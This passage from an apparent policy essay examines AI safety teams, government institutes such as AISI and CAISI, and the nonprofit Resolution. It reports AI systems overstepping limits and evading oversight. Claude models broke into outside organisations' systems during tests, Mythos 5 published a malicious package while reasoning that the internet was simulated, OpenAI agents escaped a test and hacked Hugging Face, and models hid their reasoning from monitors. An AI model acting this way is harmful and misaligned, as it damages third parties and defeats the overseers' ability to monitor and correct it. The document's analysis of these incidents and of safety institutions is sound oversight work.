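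This probably changes which people are worth gathering in one place. A company gains less than it used to from hiring another fifty researchers to try variations on known methods. Human direction did not help in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. But people had picked the ten failures and built the benchmarks, and without a benchmark the agents would have had nothing to improve. Sandia's engineers had no benchmark when they decided to burn some circuit boards, which is how they discovered that charred boards conduct electricity.

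Automation could also widen the gap between companies and outsiders, because the companies get the strongest agents first. But most university groups can afford $4 an hour, and Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents.

### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen sources, reported that the team never received close to that much. The team had an ordinary budget that executives reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

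Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% of the total every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking its promise.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was soon reinstated. Sutskever never returned to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power, although one source thought the computing shortages had begun earlier. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. Sandia's safety department also needed a powerful ally, but it kept its staff when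 it lost the first argument over refitting old bombs.

The team's research outlasted it. In December 2023 it had published experiments on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Leike moved to Anthropic and became a co-author of Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which set AI agents to work on the same problem. They measured how much of the difference between the weak model and a fully trained strong one a method recovers:

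(result − weak model) / (strong model − weak model)

Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Because OpenAI had let the team publish, a competitor could take up the problem after the team was gone.

People who left OpenAI were less free to discuss the company. Kahn describes exit agreements with a clause that let OpenAI take back shares from anyone who criticised it publicly, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Some employees could have lost much of what they had earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

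### Repeated reorganisation

OpenAI went on to dissolve three more teams with related duties, two of which appear in a list by The Next Web:

| Team | Task | Dissolved | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | May 2024 | Leaders resigned, about 25 staff moved |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing the company and the world for more powerful AI | October 2024 | Leader resigned |
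| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | February 2026 | Seven staff moved, leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Monitoring catastrophic risks | August 2026 | Other groups took over its duties |

The details of the third come from Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The main source for the fourth, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it deserves some caution. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of safety systems and a former leader of the company's safety teams had also left by mid-August. It cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

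A company can dissolve a safety team without reducing the amount of safety research it does. OpenAI argues that much of this work should be "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". A researcher who joins the group building a model may learn more about it and get changes made sooner. Stevens ranked technical immersion above independence at Sandia. But the researcher may then report to the manager responsible for the launch. Frequent moves between teams also make long projects difficult. Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about sixteen, while Sandia's department took nine years to get its first design into a bomb.

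### Anthropic's account of its own break-ins

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, since the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

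In September Anthropic retracted much of that explanation, after its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems had installed it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behaviour until they were unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

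The assessment also shows weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work. Audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A program that checks the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Interpretability could not firmly answer the practical question of whether the model's statements matched its internal state; it only "weakly suggested" that some did not.

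Outsiders could hardly have done this analysis, which required the models' internal data and a search of about 481 million records, but their involvement improved it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed some tests with internet access. Its staff found the missing records, and a fourth break-in, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR is now investigating all four break-ins, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and any extension needs Anthropic's consent.

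Anthropic corrected its own account within two months, whereas the AEC had withheld its unwelcome 1965 accident study for years. Publishing a damaging analysis of a product is good evidence that management supported the safety team at the time. It is weaker evidence that the team was independent, because management could have blocked publication.

### Who can stop a release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people told Mills about the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Some employees expect a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop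 training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common a view is in companies with thousands of staff. They may also have talked to a reporter because they had lost an argument inside their companies. But that is partly the problem, because an AI researcher who loses an argument may have nothing like the minority opinions that reached senior officials in nuclear weapon reviews.

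OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Anthropic has already slowed some of its work. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. These measures are more substantial than a pledge about computing power, but executives ordered them and could have cancelled them.

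Apparently none of these teams has a budget that executives can't cut, a right to publish over their objections, or the authority to stop a release. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release, which gives that power to directors rather than researchers. California passed a law in 2025 to protect AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require anyone to act on their reports.

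### Who pays for a failure

AT&T had to send its own repair crew when a telephone exchange broke down. An AI company similarly loses customers if its chatbot is unreliable, so it has good reason to fix ordinary mistakes. But when Claude broke into other organisations' computers, those organisations suffered much of the harm. Delay, by contrast, mainly hurts the company itself, because its competitors keep working.

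Courts can shift some of the harm back. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that a number of safety-related lawsuits name both OpenAI and Altman as defendants. Even a perfect court has limits, however, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

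A company worth $1 trillion would expect to lose only a tenth of the expected harm, or $1 billion, so it would have a financial reason to spend at most that much on removing the risk. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of it that liability can make the company consider.

Rules could close the gap, but few exist. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were still voluntary. A company that keeps its promises can therefore lose ground to one that makes none, and the companies have begun to ask for limits that would bind everyone. Anthropic wants a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal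 the most important thing the company had published in a while.

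## Public AI safety institutes and independent nonprofits

A company's safety team needs executives' consent for much of what it does. Researchers at a government institute or a nonprofit can report a danger without that consent, but they usually can't find it unless the company gives them access to the model.

### AISI and CAISI

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as part of the government's science department. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its staff test models for dangers to national security and public safety. They also research safeguards, alignment and control (limiting the harm a model could do even if its aims were bad). The science department's annual report, DSIT (2026), says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff and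 has secured access agreements with the major developers.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalls joining in April 2024 as about its fifth employee. Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, so it ran on what Reich calls "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford lent Reich to the institute at no cost to taxpayers, under a law that lets universities and foundations pay for people to work full-time for the government.

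The institute's tasks were to improve the science of testing, run tests and spread good practice. The tests covered a narrow set of dangers, mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Companies gave access voluntarily, and Reich thinks it was easy to get them to agree, since they could tell the public that outsiders had tested their models and might be in a better legal position if something went wrong. Reich worried that people would treat a test as a certificate of safety, which the institute never meant to give.

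People disagree about what happened to the institute under President Trump. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) says the government dismantled and repurposed it in less than two years. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, credits the renamed centre, CAISI, with consistently rigorous evaluations but calls its funding precarious. CAISI had $10 million a year in mid-2025.

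FAS puts that at roughly a tenth of AISI's budget. But the AISI figure it lists is the initial £100 million (about $125 million), which was not necessarily one year's spending, so the gap may be smaller. AISI still has much more money. The latest British Budget added £500 million, though this covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

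The British and American governments pay less than AI companies do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI has recruited well despite this, and its staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For the American centre, FAS recommends exemptions from normal federal hiring rules, higher pay scales and retention bonuses.

### What AISI has produced

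AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. A test in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks and, usually, the correct answers. A solver gives each task to the model, sometimes with tools such as a web browser. A scorer grades the result. Organisations that use the same three parts can compare their scores, which is difficult when each writes its own instructions and grading rules. Reich complained that companies made up their own tests, called them red teaming and put the results on their websites.

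Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States. Inspect plays part of the role in AI testing that AGREE's tests played in military electronics, but no buyer like the Pentagon enforces the results. A shared tool can also be a source of common-cause failure, because an error in a popular test would mislead all its users in the same way.

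AISI also looks for weaknesses in models before companies release them. In the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens. This is useful because a company can fix a flaw before the public gets the model. But the count doesn't show how many flaws remain, and AISI can't describe an unfixed one in detail without helping attackers.

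In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test of hacking ability so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. OpenAI's normal safeguards were also switched off.

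No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The institute then built a series of harder simulations with the National Cyber Security Centre, and within eight months two models had completed the hardest. A test that a model passes every time can't show whether the next model is better, so AISI has to keep building new ones. Toy's figures on telephone exchanges stayed useful for longer because the exchanges changed slowly.

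Nearly all of this work is measurement, as are two other studies on AISI's website. One, published in *Science*, is on how AI models persuade people. The other estimates that freely downloadable models lag four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments need such figures, but none is a method or principle that makes a model safer. Inspect comes closest to a foundational result because other people build on it, though so far they all work on AI.

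Measurement can lead to deeper findings, as it did when Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards. But those engineers worked for the laboratory that designed the weapons, while AISI has to persuade a company to change how it trains a model. It may also be too early to judge AISI, which is three years old. SRI published its proof about faulty computers eight years after its first NASA contract.

### The Alignment Project

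AISI's best chance of a foundational result may be research done by outsiders. It created the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers with more than £27 million from public, philanthropic and industry sources, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and some researchers also get computing power and expert advice. The project funds work in fields including computational complexity, economic theory, cognitive science and information theory.

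Researchers send in proposals and experts review them, so the project works more like the National Science Foundation than DARPA. Letting researchers propose the topics suits a subject where nobody knows which approach will work. OpenAI similarly argues that the field needs research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million is roughly a fifth of the fund. The company says the money does not influence selection and goes to projects that reviewers had already approved. That is a good safeguard for one round of grants, but it would be weaker if the project came to depend on OpenAI for every round, since the company could stop giving.

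### Seventeen days in the autumn of 2026

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official gave two reasons for the request, "Because they're American companies" and that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies got the models.

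Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and made it available only to some American organisations. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing. AISI could presumably still use released models as a customer, but with their safeguards on, and it could not have run a test like Zero Energy that way.

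The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph, describes the change as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. By December AISI was publishing results on OpenAI's newest models with their safeguards disabled, so the dispute evidently did no lasting damage to its relationship with OpenAI.

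The dispute still showed that a third party could stop a test even when both AISI and the company want it to go ahead, which AISI's agreements with companies can't prevent. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. American officials had a reasonable security argument, that a model able to break into a hardened network is dangerous to share before defenders have prepared, but the same argument would apply to almost every future model.

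The European Commission has the legal power that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could therefore pay up to

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

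The €15 million figure matters only for companies with sales below €500 million.

The Commission has stronger powers than AISI over models already on sale, because a company can't decline a legal demand as easily as a request. But AISI often sees models before release, when it does its most useful work, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing at that stage. A company could also keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1. Legal access is of little use without staff who know how to use it, and the US nuclear regulator had both its own research office and the power to refuse a licence.

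British politicians have begun to ask whether voluntary access is enough. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the committee's chair to the minister for AI, asked whether the incident called for new laws.

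AISI has the attention of the head of government. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and Burnham asked them to publish it. Sandia's safety engineers, by contrast, had to wait for a vice president to write to Washington for them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham then asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but left the decision to them.

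### Why AISI's alignment researchers started a nonprofit

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and researchers from its alignment team left to found a nonprofit called Resolution. They joined forces with Timaeus, a small research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to AI. The new organisation will have a large office in Berkeley, California, and plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

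Resolution's founders think tests alone can't justify confidence in a system much more capable than people. Researchers can watch a model in training and in tests, but they need to know how it will behave on long tasks in the real world, where they can't easily control it. Sandia's engineers couldn't prove their bombs safe by testing either, and turned to a design whose behaviour they could explain. Resolution wants similarly principled reasons for confidence in AI systems, and its founders argue that most safety work inside companies only reacts to problems.

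One thing they hope to prove is an asymptotic guarantee. This is a theorem showing that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level if the amount of training, data and so on is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that after n rounds of training the chance is at most

c/√n

for some constant c. If c is 1, a million rounds bring the limit down to one in a thousand. If c is 1,000, that takes a trillion rounds. A company that didn't know c would know that the method works eventually, but not when to stop.

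Such theorems exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI. Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then change real training to fit those assumptions more closely. SIFT's designers did something similar when they isolated its processors from one another, but they could inspect the wiring. Nobody yet knows how to check most of the equivalent assumptions for a neural network.

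The founders' main argument for a large organisation is that no single approach is likely to succeed, but several might fill one another's gaps. For example, Irving helped to develop a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges them. In theory, honesty is the best strategy in a well-designed debate, but the theory would be useless if training never led the systems to that strategy. Learning theory, which the Timaeus group specialises in, might show which strategies training can reach.

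Researchers in separate organisations could also work this out, but more slowly. If they compare notes every six months and superintelligent AI arrives in three years, they get about six chances. The studies of scientists who lost colleagues partly support this argument, since losing a close collaborator did far more harm than losing a colleague who only worked nearby. But they are stronger evidence for working together on the same papers than for having 80 people in one organisation.

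Pursuing several approaches also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If Resolution tries ten and each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

But the approaches share some risks. Resolution relies heavily on AI agents to speed up its research, and the founders admit that this may not work in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it doesn't, in which case everything fails, and that otherwise each approach has a 20% chance. Each one still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

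0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45

The founders see an advantage here too, because a team that runs into an obstacle can warn the others.

Size also has practical benefits. One organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects, and a funder may find it easier to make one large grant than twenty small ones. To keep some of the advantages of a small group, Resolution has a federated structure that resembles the small groups within Bell Labs. A handful of research directors will report to Irving but have substantial control over their own direction, culture and hiring. Irving's choice of directors will therefore matter a great deal.

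### Independent of companies, dependent on a funder

Joining an AI company would have given the founders access to its best models and a close view of how it trains them. They decided against it partly because their research might show that alignment is harder than people hope, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". OpenAI's repeated reorganisations and its old exit agreements make this reason convincing. The founders also think that safety research in companies has converged on too few ideas, because everyone ends up working on urgent problems with the next model. The launch post doesn't explain why the group left the government.

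Money may have been a factor. Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, that is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually do, though it doesn't try to match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It will also spend heavily on computing and on the AI systems that assist its researchers.

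The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, which would be very fast for a government. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. It has promised $108 million outright, and the other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. OpenAI's executives could cut the superalignment team's budget. No company executive has that power over Resolution, but Coefficient Giving could decline to renew its funding.

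The founders plan to raise money from more sources later. They expect many new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donations could make nonprofits less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but could also tie their income to the success of the companies they study.

Resolution also needs those companies' models. It expects some of the most capable ones to remain unavailable to the public for long periods, and companies may not give access to an organisation with poor security. A company might not be free to decide whether to grant access, as AISI found in September. AISI had a prime minister's support, and a nonprofit with foreign staff may have less influence. Much of Resolution's mathematics doesn't need the newest model, so losing access would hurt its theorists less than its experimenters.

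The founders acknowledge that they may harm other groups by competing for scarce experienced researchers. They don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, although they think new ideas often come from contact between generations. The grant includes a small budget for other organisations' research. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly, after checking for anything dangerous.

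AISI has probably lost the most. Its chief scientist and some of the people who ran the Alignment Project have left, and the rest will probably spend more of their time on testing. A government that pays less than its competitors can recruit talented people for a few years but can't easily keep them when $160 million becomes available elsewhere.

### Proposals for new public institutions

FAS wants to turn CAISI into a much larger body called CAISI+, while Wallsten, an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes a small institute to study how to govern AI:

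| | CAISI in mid-2025 | CAISI+ | Governance institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $10 million | $67–155 million | About $12 million |
| Other money | None secured | $155–275 million to set up | An endowment |
| People | Small staff | 80–150 technical staff | About 14 scholars |
| Main work | Testing models | Testing, emergency warnings, safety research | Theory of institutions and incentives |
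| Needs companies' models | Yes | Yes, sometimes including their weights | No |

CAISI+ would cost between about $490 million and $1.05 billion over its first five years. Its director would advise the president on AI risks and could send warnings directly to the White House. It would also have its own computers. FAS thinks these might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its models. But the computers would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments, because some tests require a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and anyone who stole the weights could run the model.

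The security requirement is also the best argument against the plan. FAS cites researchers who think no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, and concedes that CAISI+ could not responsibly hold the weights without a secure site. The government might spend several years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a building before it could do the most important tests. Companies already have the weights, so government staff could work on the companies' premises instead, though they would then depend on those companies.

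FAS also leaves a gap in the centre's legal power, asking officials only to study whether it needs a right to see models or to demand records after an accident. Without such a right, even a centre with ten times the money could lose access whenever a company objected. Expansion would also make Reich's worry about certificates more serious, because the public would trust a large government laboratory more than a handful of people with a borrowed budget.

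Wallsten thinks government bodies are too easy for the next administration to dismantle. University centres can also disappear, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024, and institutes that depend on industry tend towards consensus. The proposed institute would therefore have an endowment that its donors could never take back, and would keep away from political capitals. If it spent 4% of the endowment a year, it would need

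$12 million / 0.04 = $300 million

which is nearly twice Resolution's grant for a much smaller staff, though the money would last indefinitely.

The proposed institute is modeled on the RAND Corporation, where scholars developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence after the Second World War. Wallsten argues that AI has no comparable set of ideas, and that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings. The institute would study, for example, whether companies' safety promises affect what they do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an unconditional commitment not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards, and cited competition as a reason. A scholar could study why that happened without access to any AI models.

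Wallsten also lists reasons the idea might be wrong. Governments might do better to enlarge existing institutions or rely on many overlapping ones, regulation might strengthen the biggest companies, and AI might be a problem that institutions can't solve. Time seems a more serious problem, because RAND and its associates took about fifteen years to develop their ideas, while Resolution's founders think superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years. Wallsten replies that waiting only makes it harder to replace bad rules later, which is a good reason to start but doesn't make the research any faster. The institute also wouldn't directly make any model safer, and its ideas, like Laprie's definitions for computer failures, might be widely adopted without anyone being able to show that they prevented accidents.

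Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to change AISI's work instead of creating another body. They argue that AISI can no longer count on early access to models. In their view, it should help British testing companies become trustworthy suppliers, and it should also study neglected subjects, such as how to trace what an AI agent has done. Burnham has since given AISI the additional task of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

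They also argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because that would overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. Good testers would have less time for testing if they also had to read grant proposals. The departures to Resolution strengthen this argument, since AISI now has fewer people who can judge a proposal in alignment theory.

AISI already runs a fund, the Alignment Project, with reviewers and partners in place, which is partly why OpenAI chose it. DARPA has shown that a few knowledgeable managers can direct a lot of outside research. AISI is also better placed than most funders to know which weaknesses keep appearing in new models. Running the Alignment Project with a small separate staff would probably take little time away from testing, but a much larger fund could easily come to dominate the institute's work.

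Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help choose research topics in partnership with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. ARIA also has a conflict of interest to resolve. According to the Commons committee's letter, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, has accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intends to keep both positions. If ARIA funded more safety research, some applicants would be looking for faults in Anthropic's models.
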